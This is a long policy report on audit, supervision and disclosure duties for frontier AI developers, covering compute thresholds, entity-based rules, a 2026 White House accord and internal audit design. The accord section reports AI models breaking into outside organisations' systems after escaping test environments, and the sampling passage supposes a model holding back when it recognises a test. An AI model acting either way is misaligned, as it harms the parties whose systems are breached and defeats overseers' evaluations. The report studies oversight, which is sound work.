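# Audits, regulator engagement and transparency as requirements for the highest-risk frontier AI developers

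## What the requirements are and which companies they would cover

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four requirements for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. First, a company would have an internal audit team that checks its safety work, stays separate from the people it checks and reports to the board. Second, it would undergo external audits by organisations with access to non-public information. Third, it would deal with a regulator routinely, not only after an accident. Fourth, it would disclose certain facts about its models and how it handles their risks. California and the European Union have written parts of these requirements into law, some companies have accepted other parts voluntarily, and the rest exist only in bills and papers.

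The requirements are meant to address outsiders' reliance on AI companies for most of what they know about a new model's dangers. The company that built the model chooses the tests, decides how hard to push them and picks which results to publish, and it stands to earn a great deal from a release. The companies don't really dispute this. The description of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reads, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." On that page Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its research AI now performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and where its computing power goes. The figures are useful, but Anthropic selected and calculated them itself. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the company.

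Governments can't easily do all the testing themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, notes that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. It also warns that a government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits. It proposes that each company design its own safety practices and show its evidence, and that public bodies get the power to verify the company's claims.

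### Testing, auditing, supervising, disclosing

An invented example shows how four activities differ. Suppose a company has a safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. In it, the company promises to add extra safeguards before selling any model that could give a novice real help in making a pathogen. Before a release, a team gives the new model several hundred virology problems and compares its score with that of trained biologists. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. The model scores just below the threshold.

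An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor would ask more about the company than about the model. The auditor would check whether the team tested the version that customers will get or one from a month earlier, whether it tried hard to draw out the model's best answers, whether anyone moved the threshold the week before the release, and whether the executive who approved the release had seen the score.

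Supervision is continuing contact with a public authority. A regulator in this case could ask for the test records, send examiners, require the company to run the test again, and check for changes six months later. Under disclosure, the company would publish its framework, the score and perhaps the auditor's conclusion, so that biologists, customers and rivals can judge for themselves.

An audit checks whether a company kept its promise, though people often use the word for any outside test. If an independent laboratory runs the virology problems and reports the same score, the public has a second evaluation, but nobody has yet checked whether the company did what it promised.

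### Three audiences

Information can go to an auditor, to a regulator or to the public, and "full transparency" would mean something different for each.

For an auditor, full transparency means access to nearly everything, including the raw transcripts of the virology test, the model with its safeguards switched off, internal messages, and staff who may speak freely. In return, the auditor usually promises confidentiality. A regulator has less need for every transcript, but it needs the complete findings, including bad ones, soon enough to act on them, and the right to demand more. Full transparency to the public can't include everything, because a complete record of the virology test, with the model's best answers, might help someone make a pathogen, and a detailed account of the company's defences would help a thief. Someone therefore has to redact material before publication, and people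 then disagree about who may do it and whether readers can tell that something is missing.

A company can truthfully call itself transparent after satisfying only one audience. It might publish a long report that no outsider has checked. Or it might tell a regulator everything in confidence, which leaves the public unable to judge whether the regulator did its job.

### Counting operations

Laws have mostly identified the highest-risk models by their training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train them, which is a rough proxy for what they can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to models trained using ["a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26"] operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), as quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting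 reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The act counts computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses "systemic risk", once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The developer may argue against the presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

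California also considers a company's size. Its heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the American, European and industry terms for the most advanced models are not synonyms.

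CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives decent reasons for basing the threshold on compute. For a given type of model, compute tracks capability closely, and it is fairly simple to define, measure and verify. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts small developers automatically. The threshold does cover some of the obvious candidates. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times California's figure, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. But Epoch has no figure for about half of the 1,102 models it considers notable, including many of the newest leading ones, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold.

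A threshold of 10^26 training operations could miss some frontier models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, with fewer operations than that. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is the developer's own account. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) told LessWrong readers that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. One reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26 operations.

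That reply affects how California's law applies. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under the act, because training one model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. But the report California requires at a release applies only to frontier models as the act defines them, and a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations isn't one. The EU's lower threshold would still cover it.

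Lawmakers anticipated something like this. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could put riskier models below California's threshold, and noted that a state department must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions still fit. The EU can move faster, at least on paper, because the Commission may amend the thresholds itself, and the AI Act lists algorithmic and hardware efficiency as grounds for doing so, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But as computing gets cheaper, more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier will cross any fixed threshold, and lowering it would bring them in sooner.

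The newest alternative is to base the threshold on another property of the model, its pretraining loss, which measures how well it compresses text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits on themselves. Kaplan, whose article is a reply to that suggestion, rates loss highly as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a legal threshold that used loss alone would miss whatever danger that stage adds.

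### Rules that start from the company

An entity-based rule gives up on sorting models and looks at features of the company, such as its revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer a sample clause. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They treat the figure as an illustration, and they put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Under such a clause Kaplan's disclosure changes nothing. Anthropic stays in as long as it spends that much, however few operations each model takes. (Dean Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and now works at OpenAI.)

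Their main evidence was OpenAI's o1. It came out in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same 10^26 threshold. Many people had expected the next major advance to come from a far bigger training run. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before it answered, and o1 did better when it had more computing time for a question. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold.

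Ball and Ramakrishnan also think it will become less clear which operations to count. Developers now train models partly on text that other models generate, so a regulator would have to decide whether the operations spent generating that text count. It would also have to decide how to count a run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether a more efficient successor designed by a covered model is covered too. A regulator could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the resulting threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't want a law that takes effect only when a model shows dangerous behaviour, because it would give companies a reason not to look for such behaviour.

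The part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument most relevant to audits concerns dangers that don't lie in any single model. A foreign government could steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret, an unvetted employee could sabotage a safety system, or the company could quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent such things. They compare frontier developers with banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills don't usually become more dangerous after they ship. This seems right for the duties discussed here. An internal audit team or a bank-style supervisor examines how a company behaves all year round, so it would be odd if the duty to have one depended on the size of the latest training run.

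A developer might try to avoid entity-based rules by splitting itself into several companies, each spending under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat such groups as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Entity-based rules cover large companies that train models efficiently, but not companies that follow them on a small budget, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies that spend little. A spending test might well miss DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the Carnegie Endowment's example of a model that falls below California's threshold. In American government tests, DeepSeek's latest models were far easier to hijack than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

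Ball and Ramakrishnan consider some mixed approaches sensible intermediate steps. California's law is already mixed, since it sorts developers by compute and then by revenue. Because it uses revenue rather than spending, a laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would not face the state's heavier duties, whatever it was training.

### Where the package came from

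The four duties are older than any of these laws and began as voluntary good practice. In May 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who responded, 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that the leading laboratories should have third parties audit their models. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, so the result is better evidence of what the people invited already believed than of whether audits work. In October 2023, days before an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Its nine processes include all four duties: internal accountability, independent audits, notice to governments when a model reaches a risk threshold, and different information for governments, outside experts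 and the public. The document stated that none of these processes was mandatory.

These policy options first became law in California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supplied the "trust but verify" principle, and SB 53 followed within months. By October 2026, New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

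### Six questions

Schemes that promise "independent audits" can differ in almost every other way. The answers to six questions show how much a scheme requires, and the questions apply equally well to a statute, a voluntary accord or a bank examiner's routine.

1. Who chooses and pays the auditor? A company that can swap a severe auditor for a milder one has some hold over the result.
2. What may the auditor see? In the virology case, a summary of the test would hide the very things an auditor needs to find.
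3. Against what standard does the auditor judge? If the standard is the company's own safety framework, a company that promises little will pass easily.
4. Who receives the full findings? They might stop with the managers who commissioned the work, or go on to the board or a regulator.
5. What does the public get, and who may redact it?
6. What follows from a bad finding? It could be a fine, a delayed release, an awkward week in the press, or nothing.

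## The White House accord of 2026: four layers of checks without legal force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to apply four layers of controls and audits to the companies' frontier models. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The text fills one page and the signatures a second.

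According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House's later statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a speech at the company's developer conference the same day. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't cover DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer.

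### The four layers

The first layer is the company's own internal controls. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as their developers want, during training and after release. The accord lists "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Companies must also make sure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause explained by recent incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, after they reached the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The accord sets no danger threshold and prescribes no test, so each company decides how strict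 its controls should be.

For the second layer, the company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. This is close to an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found comparatively little earlier work on the subject. An important gap is that the accord doesn't require the team to be separate from the people who built the controls, so a company could ask its safety engineers to check their own work.

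The third layer is an outside auditor. Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Even an evaluator has to examine the company's controls as well as the model, so running tests on the model isn't sufficient. The wording leaves open how much the auditor may see and whether an existing arrangement, such as the agreements OpenAI announced in November with four outside assessors, is enough.

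The phrase "as intended" is a harder problem, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose the company with the virology test installs a filter to stop its model from helping anyone make a pathogen, and sets it to catch half of all dangerous requests because a stricter setting annoys paying biologists. An auditor who tests the filter and finds that it catches half can report that the control is operating as intended, without asking whether half is enough.

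The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees both sets of auditors and the staff who run the controls, receives their reports, and has to make sure that the company fixes what they find. This may be the most useful of the four layers. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The committee would let an auditor with a similar warning bypass the executives. It wouldn't necessarily help an ordinary engineer, whose warning would still have to reach the auditor or the committee first.

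The accord doesn't oblige a company to share an auditor's findings beyond its board, whether by publishing them or by sending them to the government. Yet according to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

### Dates for hiring, none for finishing

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the five commitments on 6 December and pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last column of the table lists this and other gaps.

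| Layer | What the companies agreed to do, and by when | What still has no common date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Completing the controls |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its first check |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Starting, finishing or reporting on an audit |
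| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 | Fixing whatever the committee learns is wrong |

The auditor's report has no deadline, so a company that hired an auditor on 31 December would have met every deadline even if the auditor never reported. The timetable also makes the board committee's first compliance review less useful. The review is due by the same day as the minimum standards, when the auditor may have been in the job for only a month, so most committees will probably be reviewing plans rather than compliance.

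The statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. The White House said companies will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Monitoring a model could mean little more than testing it occasionally. The difference may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but a company that wanted a less demanding audit could cite the wording.

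### The resemblance to company accounts

The four layers resemble the checks on the accounts of listed American companies. Managers run controls over the accounts, such as a rule that one person can't both approve a payment and send it. An internal audit department checks that people follow those rules. An outside accounting firm audits the accounts, and at larger companies the controls too, and an audit committee of independent directors oversees the whole arrangement. Much of the present system dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces this system, from 2017 to 2020.

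The accord copies the four layers but leaves out most of the rules that give them force. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The accord also has a board committee oversee the auditor, but the managers whose work is being audited could choose the firm and negotiate its fee. Sarbanes-Oxley also bars an accounting firm from designing a client's financial systems and then auditing them, but the accord has no such ban.

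Financial audits also differ in what the auditors judge. An accountant compares a company's books with published accounting rules that the company didn't write. When accountants audit controls, they check whether the controls are well designed and whether people follow them. The accord's "as intended" leaves out the check on design, which would have caught the half-open virology filter.

Accounting firms also answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect their work and punish bad audits. AI auditors have no equivalent. *Frontier AI auditing* recommends creating an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board, and a system for accrediting the people who conduct the audits.

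Under the accord, an AI company that gets a damning audit does not have to publish a report, and its executives do not have to certify anything. A large listed company, by contrast, must file its annual report, including the auditor's opinion, within 60 days of the end of its financial year, so investors can read it and the SEC can act on it. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the report, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

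Nobody could copy the whole system today. An accountant can check a claimed bank balance by asking the bank, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a model is safe. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Some of the accord's vagueness therefore reflects how young the field is. But setting a deadline or banning people from auditing their own designs requires no new science.

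### Zuckerberg's draft

Zuckerberg seems to have been the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the events, that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. According to other reports, which Stan summarises, he pitched the idea at that dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text.

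Early in September, Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. He may have written the accord to head off a regulator. The order of events is consistent with that motive but doesn't establish it, and industry would have run both of the options then under discussion. In public he gave a different reason, the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

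### What the accord has going for it

If the reports about the dinner are right, the accord went from idea to signature in about a week. The companies are supposed to have auditors under contract three months after that. A federal statute would almost certainly take longer, and the incidents that prompted the accord had already happened.

The accord also leaves the details to people who know the systems. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. The California guide *Trust but Verify* warns that a government acting early may entrench rules that don't work. The accord addresses that concern by letting the companies revise a standard within months, but they can also weaken it, and nobody outside the group can vote on the change.

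A law could later build on the accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories' acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They committed to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. If Congress later wrote an audit requirement, each company would already have an auditor, a board committee and some idea of what an audit costs. Signatories would also find it harder to tell Congress that such audits are impossible.

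A public promise can gain some legal force indirectly. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance while employing no auditor might face a claim. Such a claim would work only against the most blatant breaches, because the accord's terms are so loose that a company with a weak audit could truthfully say it had complied.

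### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai made the most specific public objection in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune (Desai, 2026). Desai called the accord encouraging but objected that its text has no rules on who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle assessors' conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a customer or regulator would struggle to tell which audit was better.

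In one of Desai's examples, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, the firm accepts a narrow scope, and its report is favourable. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, although the biggest risks lay outside the scope. If the firm also helped design the controls, it was evaluating its own work. In another example, an evaluator finds a serious security flaw, and the developer disputes it or presses the evaluator to narrow the finding. The board committee can act only on what reaches it, so if the evaluator gives in, the fourth layer fails along with the third.

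She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, published methods and an independent check on the quality of their work. She also thinks an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Experts of one kind don't necessarily have the skills of the other.

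Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited assessors would bring her business and might shut out some of the research groups that know most about frontier models, so there is good reason to be careful with her remedy. Anyone can check her description of the gap, because the accord is a single page and doesn't include the definitions.

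The administration doesn't regard the accord's lack of legal force as a fault. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The companies' responses varied more, according to Basu. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei, who had been calling for the industry to slow down, signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

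These replies explain why the administration prefers a voluntary accord, but they don't answer Desai. A moral obligation works when other people can see that someone has broken it. Under the accord, the government imposes no penalty and no regulator receives the reports, so the pressure has to come from customers, investors and the press. But the accord doesn't entitle any of them to see an audit. A company could hire a weak auditor, or ignore a strong one, without anyone outside the company finding out.

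The six companies could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. They already plan to meet and write common standards, and at one of those meetings they could agree on who may audit them, which business ties disqualify a firm and what the public gets to read. So far they haven't announced any plan to do this. The minimum standards due by 31 January cover the companies' own controls, not the auditors they hire to check those controls.

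## How an internal audit function would work at a frontier developer

Most banks and listed companies have an internal audit department. Its staff are employees, but they take no part in the daily business, and they tell the board of directors whether the company is keeping its risks under control. Professional auditors define internal audit as separate from the people it checks, while others use the term for any check a company runs on itself. The White House accord doesn't require this separation for its internal teams.

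*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) made an early case for such a department at AI companies. Managing risk inside a large company is an old problem, unlike some problems in AI safety that call for new inventions, such as tests for dangerous abilities. Schuett wanted AI companies to copy what other industries already do.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues worked out what an internal audit function at a frontier AI developer would involve. They started from the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, and from research on auditing and AI governance. For each of four choices (what to audit, who does it, how often, and what the auditors may see), they listed the options and weighed the benefits and drawbacks. They report no interviews with AI companies and no trial, so their recommendations rest on reasoning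 and on practices in other industries.

### Builders, overseers and auditors

The design uses the three lines model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for managing its risks. A separate group, which might include security, compliance and risk specialists, advises them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

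In the virology case, the team that built the model would be responsible for keeping it from helping anyone make a pathogen. A risk team would question a score that fell just below the danger threshold. The auditors, who would do neither job, would check whether the risk team questioned the score and whether anyone listened.

Frontier developers don't divide the work this clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Anthropic framework they scored creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves some decisions to train or release models and also oversees compliance with the framework. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer was meant to own the risk or oversee it. OpenAI has a Safety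 Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends next steps, but the company's leaders can decide without it. None of the twelve frameworks sets up a central team to coordinate all the work on risk. An internal auditor at one of these companies might find hardly anyone overseeing risk between the teams that build the models and the board, and that would be a useful first finding to report to the directors.

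Directors need that kind of report because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett cites OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a cautionary example. The board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information from them, and several directors then had to resign. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit team would have changed the outcome.

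### Independence, access and staff

The board would normally approve a short charter setting out the auditors' purpose, whom they report to and what they may demand to see. The head of the function, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board or its audit committee. The auditors also need to be independent of the product and safety teams, and their pay should not depend on launching models, because a bonus for each release would give them a reason to overlook problems.

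Professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. At a frontier developer, that would include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so Gomez and colleagues match access to the conclusion an auditor wants to reach. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and written procedures show whether it has designed a sensible control. To learn whether the control works, an auditor has to interview people, read incident records and often examine the logs and test results directly. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

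An auditor who can't get enough evidence may offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance", and should tell the board why. To get enough evidence, general auditors could read policies and minutes on ordinary company computers, while a few technical specialists examine the dangerous material in a clean room, a closed computing environment that records what they do and doesn't let them export anything.

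The company also has to decide whether to use its own staff or an outside firm. Its own staff would know the systems and work within its existing security, but few people understand both frontier AI and auditing. If the company moves safety engineers into the audit team, they may have to judge controls they recently built, so they need a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start sooner and already knows how to run an audit. But it would have to take sensitive information out of the company or work without it, and it may also want to sell the company consulting.

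Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists for particular audits. A company can move to this arrangement gradually. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then shared the work with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

### What to audit, and how often

Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels. The table lists a question for each level and the audit frequency that follows from their analysis.

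| Level | A question the auditor might ask | How fast the answer goes stale | Sensible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the dangerous-capability tests reveal what the model can really do? | Fast, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards | Every three to six months for the highest risks, and after a surprise |
| Systems around the model | Would monitoring catch misuse, and could a thief copy the weights? | More slowly | Yearly, with automated checks in between |
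| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Yearly |

Audits of the model are the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release. Governance audits are cheap and consist mostly of interviews and document reviews, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017, hackers broke into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a known flaw that it had not patched. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies at the time, and an auditor who read only the policies might have been satisfied.

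In other industries, auditors usually look at high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. That is slow for a business in which a major new model appears about every 110 days, by one estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, so three models could come out between annual audits. But if auditors covered everything every quarter, the safety staff would spend much of their time answering them. Revising the audit plan takes much less work than carrying out audits, and most of that work falls to the chief audit executive, so Gomez and colleagues suggest revisiting the plan during the year and sending auditors where the risk has grown. After an incident, auditors could do a narrower review and report within six to eight weeks.

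One sample audit plan sets aside 100 days for auditing the tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 for the filters that block harmful answers and 80 for the company's response to incidents. These three audits alone would take 280 days of work, more than one auditor could do in a year.

Each audit starts with something that could go wrong, such as a cyberattack carried out with the company's model. The auditors trace the steps from a dangerous ability to the attack and mark the points where the company could stop it. They pick one of those points and check first whether the control there is well designed, then whether it works in practice.

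In one of the paper's illustrative findings, on incident logs, the company routinely deletes conversations before its investigators can read them, so it can't work out what went wrong and may let the same thing happen again. The auditors rate the finding as medium and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management replies, the information security team takes responsibility for the change, and the report sets a due date. The auditors later ask for proof that the team has made the change. If it hasn't, they can take the matter to the board, but they can't fine anyone or stop a release themselves.

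### Fifty-nine clean releases

Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a developer requires a named manager to sign off each model's dangerous-capability tests before the model reaches users. Over several years, the developer has made 10,000 releases, most of them small updates or versions customised for one client. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that the manager signed before the launch in every case.

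Suppose that 5 percent of all the releases had broken the rule. The chance that any one randomly chosen release was clean would then be 0.95, and the chance that all 59 were clean would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048, or about 4.8 percent.

If the rule failed 5 percent of the time, a sample of 59 would have less than the customary one-in-twenty chance of containing no breaches, so if the auditor finds none, the true rate is probably lower. Fifty-nine is the smallest sample that meets this threshold (with 58 the chance is 5.1 percent). The chance that the rate is below 5 percent also depends on how likely breaches seemed before the auditor looked, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

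A sample of 59 could easily miss a rarer breach. If 1 percent of the releases had broken the rule, 100 models would have gone out without a signature, yet the auditor would still see 59 clean releases about 55 percent of the time. Reaching the same confidence about a 1 percent rate would take a sample of about 300. The auditor must also choose the sample, because a launch team that picked its own files could leave out the embarrassing ones. Some releases matter more than others, so a sensible auditor would check every major new model and sample only the rest. The most likely breach may be the flagship model that the company rushed out to beat a rival.

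Even a large sample can't show whether the tests are any good, because the paperwork for a flawed test would look the same as for a sound one. The manager might have signed off a virology test that used questions from the model's training data, or one where the testers tried only once to get a dangerous answer. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back.

The auditor has to examine the tests. Schuett suggests asking how the company decides which abilities to test for, sitting in when staff discuss the results, and challenging interpretations that favor launching on schedule. Gomez and colleagues add a check of the model's digital fingerprint, to see whether the version on sale is the one that passed the tests. The auditor should also question the rule, because it protects "users" and so wouldn't stop the company's own staff from using a powerful model for months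 before anyone tested it.

### Why put auditors on the payroll

Internal auditors, as employees, can watch a problem develop. An outside team that arrives shortly before a launch sees the tests the company has finished. An internal auditor might hear in March that the testing team has lost half its staff and ask how that will affect a release planned for June, which gives the company time to hire people or move the date. The auditor can also check in September whether anything changed.

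The other practical advantage is secrecy, because in-house auditors can examine weights, unreleased models and security plans without the company sending copies elsewhere. That removes one common excuse for denying access, although a dishonest employee could still leak something.

Schuett also proposes that internal audit receive warnings from staff. For example, an engineer might believe a model is dangerous while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. An audit team that doesn't answer to the research lead could take the warning to the board without sensitive details leaving the company. Schuett concedes that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors.

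The evidence that internal audit departments work comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have all three. Catching fraud is also a different task from judging whether a virology test is hard enough.

The auditors would annoy people and sometimes delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's methods and might have added weeks or months. Rushing a launch can be expensive too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

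### The charge of safety-washing

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", making a company look safer without making it safer. When a company audits itself without broad outside input, it also decides which dangers count. Nobody would accept a business writing its own accounting rules, or refusing an outside audit because its own staff had checked the accounts.

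Critics of company-controlled audits object that the company can treat each bad result as a fault to patch, run the check again and announce a pass. The patch may hide the problem without removing it, and outsiders never learn that the first version failed. These critics want auditors to report a safety failure even when the company fixed it before release.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly warns that relying too much on internal audits could produce safety claims that nobody can verify, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on the goodwill of the company conducting the audit.

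Supporters of internal audit accept much of this. Schuett writes that developers shouldn't "grade their own homework" and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticizes companies' internal compliance structures but still values internal audits and objects only to relying on them alone. The main reply is that an internal audit report is for the board, and that directors who want to know whether their company follows its own rules would be worse off without it. On this view, the washing starts when the company uses the report to impress the public or to justify refusing an external audit.

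That reply seems right, but it assumes that the directors want to hear bad news and that the auditors will report it. Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. If the chief executive also dominates the board, a damning report can lead to no action.

Manheim and colleagues would have outsiders set the standards and would give auditors a reporting line outside the company. The outside reporting line would change the design considerably, because in the version Gomez and colleagues describe, findings go to management and the board but not to the public. It would also help outsiders learn about faults that the company fixes quietly. Early repair is much of the reason to have internal auditors, so the company should still fix faults at once, but it could keep a record of the original failure that an external auditor or regulator would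 have the right to read.

### Who has one now

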